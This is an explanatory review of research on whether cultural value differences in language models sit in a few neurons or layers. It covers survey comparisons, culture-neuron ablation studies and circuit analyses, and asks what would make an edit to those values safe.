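# Are cultural value differences in language models localized enough to edit safely?

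## What it means to locate and edit a cultural value in a model

A cultural value is a priority or a judgement of right and wrong whose average strength differs between societies. Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing or answer a question. When a question involves values, such as how to raise a child or how far to defer to authority, their answers tend to be closer to the opinions of some societies than of others. Researchers have begun to look inside the models for the parts that produce this tendency, partly to explain it and partly in the hope of changing it without retraining the whole model. Whether they can change it safely depends on whether the model's values are located in a few identifiable parts or spread throughout the network.

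### Comparing a model's answer with a country's

Whether a child should learn obedience or independence is a question of cultural values. The World Values Survey (WVS), an international research programme that has run since 1981, asks a version of this question. Interviewers show people a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home and ask them to choose up to five as especially important. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) reports the answers from 24 countries, taken from the latest WVS wave and its European sister survey.

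| Country | Chose obedience | Chose independence |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 58% | 31% |
| Egypt | 56% | 14% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 54% |
| United States | 21% | 56% |
| Norway | 17% | 85% |
| China | 6% | 79% |

The gaps are large, and they do not simply separate the West from everyone else, since Chinese respondents chose obedience less often than Norwegians did. Responses within a country can also change over time, as in Great Britain, where the share choosing obedience fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022.

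A researcher can give a language model the same list and score its reply in the same way, usually with the Autonomy Index. Choosing obedience and religious faith moves the index in one direction, and choosing independence and determination moves it in the other. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists this index as one of ten items that place a society on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a two-axis summary of WVS data. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values combines the index with questions about the importance of God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The axis from survival to self-expression values covers happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and a choice between national goals such as keeping order and protecting free speech. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' relative positions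 as very stable since the early 1980s, although most populations drift toward the secular and self-expression ends as they grow richer and better educated.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of the map on language models. Its revised version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey and asked it the ten questions, repeating this for most models with ten wordings of the instruction. They then standardized the answers against the human data, applied the weights that produce the human map, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from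 Jordan. All five leaned toward self-expression, but their positions on the traditional-secular axis varied. Tao and colleagues could not say whether the English prompts, the training text or the people who built the models caused these results.

The map summarizes differences between national averages better than differences between people. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies. When Tao and colleagues analyzed individual people's answers, the axes explained 39%. Some drop is expected because single answers are noisy.

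### Whether the skew persists

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and found the same broad direction. Ten models gave enough answers to place on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, including three versions of the Chinese model Qwen. Several of these models have openly available weights, which researchers outside the developer need to inspect or edit a model.

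Newer models lean the same way, but less strongly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash against 40 countries. When asked about a named country, three of the four still placed it too high on self-expression, while Gemini showed no significant error on that axis. Naming the country nevertheless cut the mean error against the survey from between 0.49 and 0.62 to between 0.15 and 0.24, on a scale where the average country sits 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The models evidently have a good deal of cultural knowledge (facts about a society, including what its members value) that does not shape their answers until the prompt calls for it.

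Work on everyday norms also shows this difference between knowledge and default values. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models rate 150 situations, first for each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. The ratings with no society named resembled the models' own ratings for the United States more than the norms Americans actually report. Among each model's ratings for the 90 societies, those for the United States were the closest match in three models and the second closest in the fourth. Among the norms people in the 90 societies actually report, those of Americans ranked only 4th to 24th closest.

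A model's exact "home" culture is much less certain. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places answers given as a "typical person" in the Catholic European zone of the map, not the Protestant one. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with six countries on different value dimensions. It puts five of the models closest to the United States but finds that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 align strongly with Iran. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing only the tone of the instruction, from neutral to friendly or combative, could move a model by up to 2.4 map units, which is as far apart as some countries are. Of their ten items, the one on children's qualities was the most stable. For the median model, neither rewording nor random sampling changed the answer. This makes obedience versus independence a fairly good value for testing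 an edit.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the numbers for the final token determine which token the model will produce next.

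Each layer adds to the residual stream through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between tokens, so what an early sentence in a story said about a girl can reach the word "she" much later. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) then work on each token separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream. The neuron's activation, a single number for each token, scales that pattern. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes recent work suggesting that MLPs store factual associations. This is one reason to ask whether a "culture neuron" holds a value or only a fact.

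A direction is a pattern across many dimensions of the residual stream. Researchers call a direction a feature when it seems to stand for one recognizable concept. A single neuron sometimes matches a feature, but according to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these patterns by rewriting the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task.

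### How researchers intervene

A researcher can give a model a made-up story in which a ten-year-old wants to leave the school club her father chose, then ask whether she should (A) do as he says or (B) decide for herself. The researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, change something inside the model, and measure the probabilities again.

Ablation, which some papers call masking, sets chosen activations to zero. If a model favors A but stops favoring it when a group of neurons is ablated, those neurons contributed to that preference.

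Activation patching needs two runs of the model, one on a story set in Egypt and one on the same story set in Norway. The researcher copies the activation at one layer from the Egyptian run into the Norwegian run. If the Norwegian answer then moves toward the Egyptian one, that layer carries some of the difference between them. The researcher repeats this for each layer or attention head to find which ones carry the difference.

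Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, obtained such directions from pairs of texts that share a situation and differ only in the option attached to it. In their notation,

v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻) and h′ = h + αv

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at one layer for the two options, n is the number of pairs, and v is their average difference. The second formula adds v to the activation h, with α setting the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way. Without the added vector, the model behaves as it did before.

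A weight edit changes selected parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and the change applies to every later conversation. The established editing methods are designed to change single facts, and Naseem lists their scope as primarily factual, with side effects as a risk. An edit that replaces a country's capital has one right answer, whereas an edited value has to show up in many situations that share no wording.

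### Four senses of "localized"

Localization means finding where a model represents or computes something. In a paper, the claim that a cultural value is localized may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The value may be *concentrated*, meaning that a small share of the model's parts carries most of it. Whether it is depends on which parts one counts, such as neurons or directions. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, each on average 0.05 units more active when a story favours obedience. Each neuron's activation also varies between stories for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, so the shift is too small to read the value off a single neuron. But suppose all the neurons write along the same direction with equal weight. The shifts then add up to 4,096 × 0.05 = 204.8, while the unrelated variation, if independent between neurons,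 has a standard deviation of only √4,096 = 64. Along that direction, stories that favour obedience are on average 204.8 / 64 = 3.2 standard deviations from other stories, enough to sort the two correctly about 19 times in 20.

Finding that a value is confined to one layer doesn't show how many neurons in that layer carry it. If no other layer writes along the direction, the value is confined to one layer out of dozens, but it is still spread over thousands of neurons. Ablating 40 of them, about 1%, lowers the separation only from 3.20 to 3.18, while subtracting the direction at that layer removes the separation completely. In a different model, a single neuron could produce the same separation, and ablating that neuron would erase the value.

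The parts of the model that hold the value may also be *selective*, meaning that they matter for one culture or value and not for others. A value can be concentrated in a few parts that are not selective. Dang and colleagues searched three small open models, each with 28 to 36 layers, for the layers where steering worked best, and kept four in each. They took this as a sign that cultural information is concentrated, although they chose to keep exactly four. Steering at those layers along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map also moved the models along the other.

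Parts of a model are *necessary* for a behaviour if it disappears without them. Ablation tests for this by switching parts off, but the results can mislead. It can flag a neuron that helps the model tell option A from option B, because every answer in the survey depends on that neuron, even though it is unrelated to Egypt or obedience. It can also miss a neuron that does carry the value, because other neurons may compensate when it is off.

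Finally, parts are *sufficient* if changing them alone changes the behaviour. Steering and weight edits test this. Success does not prove that the model normally uses those parts to produce the behaviour, since a strong enough push along a direction may change an answer that the model usually reaches by other means. That may not matter to someone who only wants to change the answer. They need sufficiency for the edit to work and selectivity to avoid side effects. Ablating supposed culture neurons mostly tests necessity, which guarantees neither sufficiency nor selectivity.

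### Four tests of a safe edit

Suppose a developer wants a model to give more weight to obedience when it advises families in Egypt. What would count as doing this safely?

The edit should shift the intended value in situations that were not used to make it. Dang and colleagues tested this by writing 600 dilemmas set in families, workplaces and the law, deriving their directions from half of them and testing on the rest. Testing on new stories in the same format is the minimum. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of a phrase, and these changes often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. An edit with a smaller effect than that is weak evidence that the value has changed. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, had models act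 in four roles, including adviser and judge of someone else's conduct. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale depending on the framing, but the ranking of the twenty models stayed fairly stable. Comparing a model's answers to identical questions before and after an edit, across several roles, is therefore safer than relying on its absolute scores.

An edit should not change the model's other values or its picture of other cultures. Obedience shares an axis with religion, abortion and national pride, so editing it could easily change the model's answers on those topics too. The model's answers about Norway should also stay the same, as should its answers to a user who has named no country, unless the developer meant to change them. Checking a few related items is not enough, because Khan and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a culture on some dimensions poorly predicted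 its agreement on the rest.

An edit must also preserve the model's abilities and safeguards. Abilities are easier to check, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after the edit. Safeguards need separate checks because damage to them can be mistaken for a successful edit. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1-8B declined to rate the justifiability of homosexuality or abortion under all 30 instructions they tried. If an edited version of such a model began to answer, researchers could measure its position on the map for the first time, and they might record a shift in values when the edit had actually weakened the model's tendency to refuse.

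Finally, the edit must preserve the variety of views within the culture. In the King's College London figures, 56% of Egyptians chose obedience, so 44% did not. A model that recommends obedience in every Egyptian story matches the majority view each time but still misrepresents the country. Many evaluations cannot detect this because they collect one answer per question and compare it with a national average. Daryani and colleagues instead asked each model to state what share of a population would choose each option, and averaged ten such replies. This shows whether the model can describe the spread of views in Egypt, but not whether its advice to an Egyptian parent allows for the views of the 44%. To test that, a researcher has to examine the advice itself across many stories and kinds of family.

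## The case that culture sits in a small set of neurons

If a model's handling of Iranian culture depended on a few thousand neurons out of several hundred thousand, a developer could edit those and leave the rest alone. The best evidence that such neurons exist comes from two studies. In each, setting a selected group of roughly 1% of a model's neurons to zero made the model much worse on cultural material and changed it less elsewhere. One study selected neurons by how often they are active, and the other by how much they contribute to a correct answer.

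The idea comes from work on languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran text in seven languages through several open models and looked for neurons that were active mostly on one or two of those languages. In the largest version of Llama 2, about 23,000 neurons, or 1%, met this criterion. Ablating the ones for Simplified Chinese lowered the quality of the model's Chinese answers, as graded by GPT-4, from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, but barely changed its Vietnamese answers (3.70 to 3.64). Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%. If so few neurons can control a model's language, perhaps a similar number control its culture.

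### Scoring neurons by how often they are active

Tang and colleagues' method is called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It counts a neuron as active on a token when its activation is above zero. For each neuron, the researcher finds the share of tokens in each language k on which it is active, pₖ, then rescales these shares so that they add up to one and computes their entropy:

p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ and LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

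Entropy is high when a neuron is about equally active on every language and low when a few languages account for most of its activity. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to texts sorted by culture and call the result culture activation probability entropy (CAPE).

A neuron might be active on 60% of the tokens in Persian texts and on 4% of the tokens in texts from each of five other cultures. The six shares add up to 0.80, and dividing each by that total gives 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others. The entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 5 × 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.96 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active on texts from all six cultures would have the maximum entropy, ln 6, or about 1.79 nats.

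A low score does not mean that a neuron is specific to one culture. A neuron active on 60% of both Danish and German tokens, and on 4% of tokens in each of the other four languages, scores about 1.14. The 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* notes that LAPE counts neurons shared by several languages as specific to those languages if their entropy is low enough. The score also doesn't reflect how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.6% of Persian tokens and 0.04% of tokens in each other language would also score 0.96, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a minimum level of activity, which in the largest Llama 2 meant being active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.

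Both papers then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because neurons are selected by rank, this step finds about the same number of "culture neurons" in any model, even one where no neuron has much to do with culture. The set's small size is therefore an assumption of the method, and only ablation can show whether these neurons matter more than others.

### Culture neurons minus language neurons

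To find culture neurons, Namazifard and Galke assembled MUREL, a collection of 69 existing datasets with 85.2 million tokens covering six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The amount of text per culture ranges from 10.8 million tokens for Persian to 19.9 million for German. The collection includes proverbs, idioms, poems, dialects, polite requests and descriptions of social norms. It also includes questions from the World Values Survey, which the researchers rewrote as statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). They turned each possible response into a separate statement, so the German texts can include a claim that family is unimportant, regardless of what most Germans believe.

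The researchers ran CAPE on 10 million MUREL tokens per culture and LAPE on 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language. They removed from each culture's neurons any that were also neurons for its language, and called the rest "pure" culture neurons. They did this in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Most of them were in the upper layers, though Llama-2-7b, which was trained mostly on English text, had a second cluster near the bottom.

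Namazifard and Galke tested the effect of ablation by measuring perplexity on 100,000 held-out MUREL tokens per culture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Ablating a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts and had little effect on the other five, while ablating the same number of random neurons barely changed it. For Llama-3.1-8b, they report that ablating only the pure neurons produced about 76.3% of the increase from ablating all the culture neurons. The pure neurons thus seem to have a large effect for their number, although 76.3% may not be their share of the total, since ablating two groups together can raise perplexity by more or less than the sum of ablating each.

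This is fairly good evidence of both necessity and selectivity, at least for predicting these texts. The paper also found that no neuron was in the pure set of all six cultures, which Namazifard and Galke interpret as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. This finding is weaker evidence, because a neuron active on all six has close to the maximum entropy, so the method would almost never select it.

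### Whether the subtraction removes language

MUREL pairs each culture with one language. Its texts for Persian culture are in Persian, for example, and a single "English" culture represents every society that writes in English. A neuron that responds only to Persian spelling would therefore get the same low CAPE score as one that responds to Persian customs, and only the subtraction can distinguish them.

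The subtraction removes only neurons that also fall within the lowest 1% on Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to common Persian verb endings and has no connection with culture would stay in the pure set if it ranked just inside the cutoff on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia. There may be many such neurons, because nothing suggests that a model's language neurons stop at 1%. Tang and colleagues tried cutoffs of up to 10% for French. Ablating the larger sets significantly raised perplexity on French but changed it relatively little on most other languages, except Spanish, which is closely related to French.

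MUREL also differs in style from Wikipedia's encyclopedic prose, since it contains slang, dialogue and dialect, including Swiss German. A neuron that is active on informal German or Swiss spellings might rarely be active on the German Wikipedia, so the subtraction would not remove it. It would then count as cultural even though it detects a style of writing.

This concern is stronger because LAPE neurons seem to track a language's script more than the language itself. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts in Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order. This changed most of the LAPE neurons. Across the non-Latin scripts they tested, the sets for the original and rewritten texts typically had less than 30% of their combined members in common. Shuffling the words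 within each sentence changed the sets much less. Grammar and other structural properties were easier to read from the models' deeper layers, but LAPE did not select neurons mainly on that basis. Subtracting LAPE neurons may therefore remove the effect of the script in Persian Wikipedia text but leave much of the rest of the language in place.

Perplexity on MUREL cannot distinguish cultural neurons from language neurons, since damage to a model's Persian would raise perplexity just as damage to its knowledge of Iran would. A better test would use texts about Iran in English, or texts from two countries that share a language. Namazifard and Galke themselves call for tests of the models' behaviour beyond perplexity. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) reran CAPE on a version of Gemma-3-12b and got different results.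 They suspect that most of the neurons CAPE finds are language neurons.

### Scoring neurons by what they contribute

Yamamoto and colleagues also object to counting activations at all. Most tokens in a text about Iranian food have nothing to do with Iran, so a neuron that matters only at the word for a particular dish may look inactive. Negative activations can carry information too, and LAPE and CAPE treat them as if the neuron were off. Their own method, CULNIG, estimates how much each neuron adds to the probability of the correct answer to a question about a culture:

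s = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's activation, P is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and ∂P/∂n is the gradient, or how fast P changes as n changes. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.03 has a score of 0.06.

The score approximates the effect of ablation. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by −n, so if P changed at a constant rate along the way, it would fall by n × ∂P/∂n. In the example, P would fall from 0.70 to about 0.64. This is a first-order Taylor expansion of P around the neuron's actual activation. The approximation saves a lot of computation. Yamamoto and colleagues examined neurons in both the MLPs and the attention heads, and Gemma-3-12b has about 1.13 million of these. Ablating them one at a time would take over a million runs per question, but the gradient provides all the scores at once. Scoring a whole model took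 at most four hours.

CULNIG's approximation can miss important neurons when the model is very confident. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one leads by 4 on the scale that the model converts into probabilities, so P is 0.98. If one neuron supplies 3 of those 4 points, ablating it leaves a lead of 1 and lowers P to 0.73, a drop of 0.25. The approximation scores that neuron at only about 0.05, because P hardly responds to small changes when it is so close to 1. Missed neurons don't invalidate the ablation results, which came from masking the selected neurons and measuring the effect.

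The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. One item asks what snack is common for preschool children in the UK and gives four options: cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. To exclude neurons that only help the model handle multiple-choice questions, Yamamoto and colleagues made a control version of each item that keeps the options and the formatting instructions but omits the question. They then subtracted each neuron's score on the control from its score on the original.

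Other neurons might just carry the country's name from the question to the answer. To find these, the researchers wrote short reading exercises in which the answer is always a country named in the passage. In one, a student applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one and spends the summer there. The model has to say where he went, which takes no knowledge of either country. The researchers dropped any neuron from the set if it was among the top 1% on these exercises.

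Both controls reduced the damage that masking did to other abilities. Without the reading exercises as a control, masking the selected neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on such exercises from 100% to zero, and phi-4's from 100% to 0.13%. With that control, the two models scored 96% and 100%. Leaving out the other control produced a smaller set of neurons in Gemma-3-12b, but masking them did more harm to performance on general language tasks.

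CULNIG also uses each neuron's highest score across the tokens in the question. When Yamamoto and colleagues used the average instead, masking the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on BLEnD only from 64.2% to 59.5%. With the highest score, accuracy fell to 37.9%. This supports their argument that the relevant signal appears at only a few tokens.

### What happens when the neurons are masked

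The main test concerns culture-general neurons, which support answers about many cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues selected these neurons using questions about food, sport and working life, then tested the models on education, family and holidays. They also used CulturalBench, a separate set of questions about 45 countries, and three general benchmarks. CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, and MRPC tests whether it can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

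Each cell below shows the percentage correct before and after masking. The figure in brackets is the average for ten random sets of the same number of neurons. Guessing would score 25% on the two cultural benchmarks, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 50% on QNLI.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 64.2 → 37.9 (63.6) | 78.1 → 62.0 (77.3) | 79.7 → 75.1 (79.2) | 75.4 → 72.8 (75.5) |
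| Gemma-3-27b | 61.4 → 40.0 (62.2) | 81.3 → 69.8 (78.3) | 80.9 → 79.3 (78.4) | 91.4 → 90.8 (87.6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 (65.5) | 76.9 → 57.1 (76.0) | 81.8 → 75.2 (80.9) | 71.3 → 76.2 (71.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 (57.8) | 70.5 → 36.9 (67.3) | 76.7 → 52.0 (72.8) | 64.4 → 48.6 (55.8) |
| phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 (63.3) | 78.3 → 57.7 (76.9) | 80.4 → 70.6 (78.9) | 89.2 → 85.8 (87.0) |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5 (57.6) | 71.7 → 56.8 (71.1) | 79.7 → 71.9 (78.9) | 74.6 → 70.3 (74.2) |

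Masking 8,087 neurons in Gemma-3-12b, about 0.7% of those examined, removed two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on BLEnD and 30% on CulturalBench, but only 8% on CommonsenseQA. The drop was statistically significant in all six models on BLEnD, and on CulturalBench in all but Gemma-3-27b, where masking random neurons also sometimes did serious harm. Scores on MRPC moved by less than two points, except in Llama-3.1-8B, which lost almost five.

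Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 25 points, and on QNLI it ended up slightly below chance. Random masking also lowered its accuracy, by four points on CommonsenseQA and nine on QNLI, so the model is somewhat fragile, but this accounts for only part of the damage. Yamamoto and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA includes some cultural questions, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. Those questions may help explain the smaller losses in the other models, but not why Llama lost so much more, because all six models answered the same questions. The neurons CULNIG found in Llama-3.1-8B therefore support much more than culture.

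The case for a small set is stronger in Gemma-3-12b because larger sets were also tested. The original set was the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons. Masking 2% of MLP neurons instead of 1% lowered accuracy on BLEnD by only another 1.5 points, to 36.4%, while CommonsenseQA fell by 3.1 points and QNLI by 4.1. The added neurons therefore mattered at least as much for general tasks as for BLEnD. CAPE has no comparable evidence for its cutoff. With 3% masked, however, Gemma still scored 35.3% on BLEnD, about ten points better than guessing, so some of what it needs for these questions lies outside the selected neurons.

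The damage extends beyond English multiple-choice questions. Yamamoto and colleagues also asked BLEnD questions in each culture's own language and let the models write short answers. Gemma-3-12b's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% under random masking, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.9% to 20.6%, compared with 39.4%. Gemma lost about a sixth of its correct answers, a much milder effect than on the multiple-choice questions. Some of the neurons may have been helping it with the multiple-choice format, which the researchers used to find them.

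Masking the neurons also lowered most models' scores on tests of etiquette and values. Training Gemma on general tasks damaged its cultural knowledge more when the training changed the MLPs that contained many of these neurons. The neurons clustered in the early and middle layers of all six models, while Namazifard and Galke found theirs mostly in the upper layers.

### One country at a time

CULNIG also has a version for someone who wants to change a model's treatment of one culture without erasing its knowledge of the others. It scores neurons on a single country's questions and keeps only those that score clearly higher for that country than for the other cultures in BLEnD. Yamamoto and colleagues applied it to eight countries and found between 2,101 and 3,041 neurons per country in Gemma-3-12b.

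Each country's neurons were masked in six models, and the 16 cultures in BLEnD were ranked by how much accuracy fell, with 1 for the largest drop. The target country always had the best average rank across the models. China and South Korea ranked first in every model when their own neurons were masked. Iran's neurons were less selective. Masking them gave Iran an average rank of 3.5 and Indonesia 4.0.

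The researchers conclude that related cultures share neurons, and some results fit. Masking Indonesia's neurons did the most harm to Indonesia and then to West Java, an Indonesian province that BLEnD treats separately. Spain was the second most affected when Mexico's neurons were masked. But Spain was also second for China's neurons, with an average rank of 3.7, while South Korea was near the bottom at 10.8. Masking the UK's neurons affected other European countries more than the rest of the world (average ranks of 5.4 and 9.5), but region made almost no difference for Indonesia's neurons (8.97 and 9.00). In Llama-3.1-8B, masking Indonesia's neurons hurt performance on every culture, and Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that these neurons help the model understand the task.

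Editing one country's neurons would therefore probably change the model's answers about other countries too, and an editor could not reliably predict which ones from geography or history. The neurons are selective only in the sense that answers about the target country degrade most.

### Pictures, with the language held constant

A study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provides a useful check because it separates culture from language. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of four-option questions about photographs from many countries. One photograph shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. All the questions were in English, so a neuron could not appear culture-sensitive merely by responding to Marathi or Norwegian text.

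They compared several ways of choosing 1% of the MLP neurons for each of 25 cultures, including an entropy method based on LAPE. Their own method, ConAct, finds the share of each culture's tokens on which a neuron is active, then subtracts the second-highest share from the highest. A neuron active on 60% of Persian tokens and 4% of each other culture's tokens would score 0.56. A neuron most active on Danish and German, at equal rates, would score zero. They used half the questions to select the neurons and the other half to test the effect of masking them. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about the target culture and about the others.

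| Model | ConAct: target | ConAct: others | Entropy: target | Entropy: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −4.4 | −4.4 |

In the first two models, ConAct found neurons that mattered several times more for their own culture than for others. This is the cleanest evidence of selectivity in this line of work, because language cannot explain it. But the effects are small compared with the 20-to-30-point drop on BLEnD from masking culture-general neurons. The method had little effect in LLaVA, where hardly any neurons varied strongly in activity between cultures.

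The entropy method found almost no selectivity in any of the three. Once every question was in English, low entropy no longer picked out neurons that mattered to a particular culture. This is a reason for caution about CAPE, but not a direct refutation. Zhao and colleagues chose the most active neurons from a low-entropy pool, which may have favoured neurons that are active whatever the culture. Their benchmark also tests recognition of food, clothing and places, whereas MUREL consists of text.

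Selectivity also weakened among more similar cultures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers chose separate neurons for questions from each of six language communities in India. Masking the Hindi neurons lowered accuracy on the Hindi questions by two points, but masking the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by four points, or four answers out of 101. Among seven Spanish-speaking countries, masking Mexico's neurons lowered accuracy on questions about Mexico by 6.8 points. Masking one country's neurons often changed between 7.5% and 12% of the answers about another. By comparison, masking Chile's own neurons changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, and masking Uruguay's changed 11.4% of the answers about Uruguay.

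## The case that culture is bound up with language and spread across layers

Masking neurons shows how much worse a model does without them, but reveals little about how the rest of the network arrives at an answer. Several research groups have instead traced how models process cultural questions from layer to layer. Their results suggest that a model processes the same question about Mexico very differently in Spanish and in Chinese, and that it settles on a culture gradually over many layers. If so, editing a few neurons might change the model's answers in one language but not in another.

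### Comparing paths through the model

In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 50 questions from BLEnD about each of seven countries. They translated every question into all seven countries' languages, treating national varieties such as American and British English as separate languages. They also turned the questions into unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", so that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would produce the answer as its next word.

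To trace the path to each answer, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. The features and the connections between them form a circuit. Cho and colleagues rescaled the connection weights in each circuit so that their sizes added up to one, then measured the overlap between two circuits with a weighted Jaccard score:

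J = Σ min(aₑ, bₑ) / Σ max(aₑ, bₑ)

Here aₑ and bₑ are the weights of connection e in the two circuits. Identical circuits score 1. If all weights are positive and the two circuits share 60% of their weight, the score is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43.

| What differs between the two sets of questions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Country, with the language fixed | 0.25 on average (0.04 to 0.60) |
| Language (Korean, English, Spanish or Chinese), with the country fixed | 0.01 to 0.03 |
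| American or British English, with the country fixed | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Spanish of Spain or of Mexico, with the country fixed | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| Korean of the South or of the North, with the country fixed | 0.06 to 0.38 |

Changing the country left much of the path intact, while changing the language replaced nearly all of it. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores its cultural understanding mainly in language-dependent paths.

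But their scores also seem to depend on the form of the sentence. For questions in English, the seven countries fall into two groups. South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK overlap with one another at 0.30 to 0.56, and Spain, Mexico and China at 0.43 to 0.54, but pairs that cross the groups score only 0.15 to 0.19. Culture can't easily explain why British questions overlap more with North Korean ones (0.30) than with Spanish ones (0.18 or 0.19). In English, the names in the first group have two words, counting "the UK", and those in the second have one. If one extra word can lower the overlap this much, some of the drop between languages may also come from differences in wording and word order.

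The two Koreas are an exception to the pattern of similar languages sharing paths. The paths for questions about South Korea and North Korea overlap at 0.44 to 0.57 in English, Spanish and Chinese, but at only 0.10 in South Korean wording and 0.04 in North Korean wording. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model's internal paths reflect the countries' unusual political situation, but they leave the cause open. Sentence form may also matter, since in South Korean wording the paths for questions about South Korea overlap more with those for Spain (0.31) than with those for North Korea.

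### What survives translation

The language of a question can also affect which culture a model's answer reflects, even when the question mentions no culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, and put them to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to a culture. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language.

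This could happen without any deep connection between language and values. Someone who asks for business advice in Hindi probably lives in India, so a sensible answer might mention Indian banks or laws, and those names would survive translation. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such names help identify the source language. They collected cultural references, such as holidays, dishes and institutions, from stories and news articles that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese. A classifier identified the source language of a reference 99.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% when the researchers translated the references into English, and to 55.8% when they also replaced names with a neutral token.

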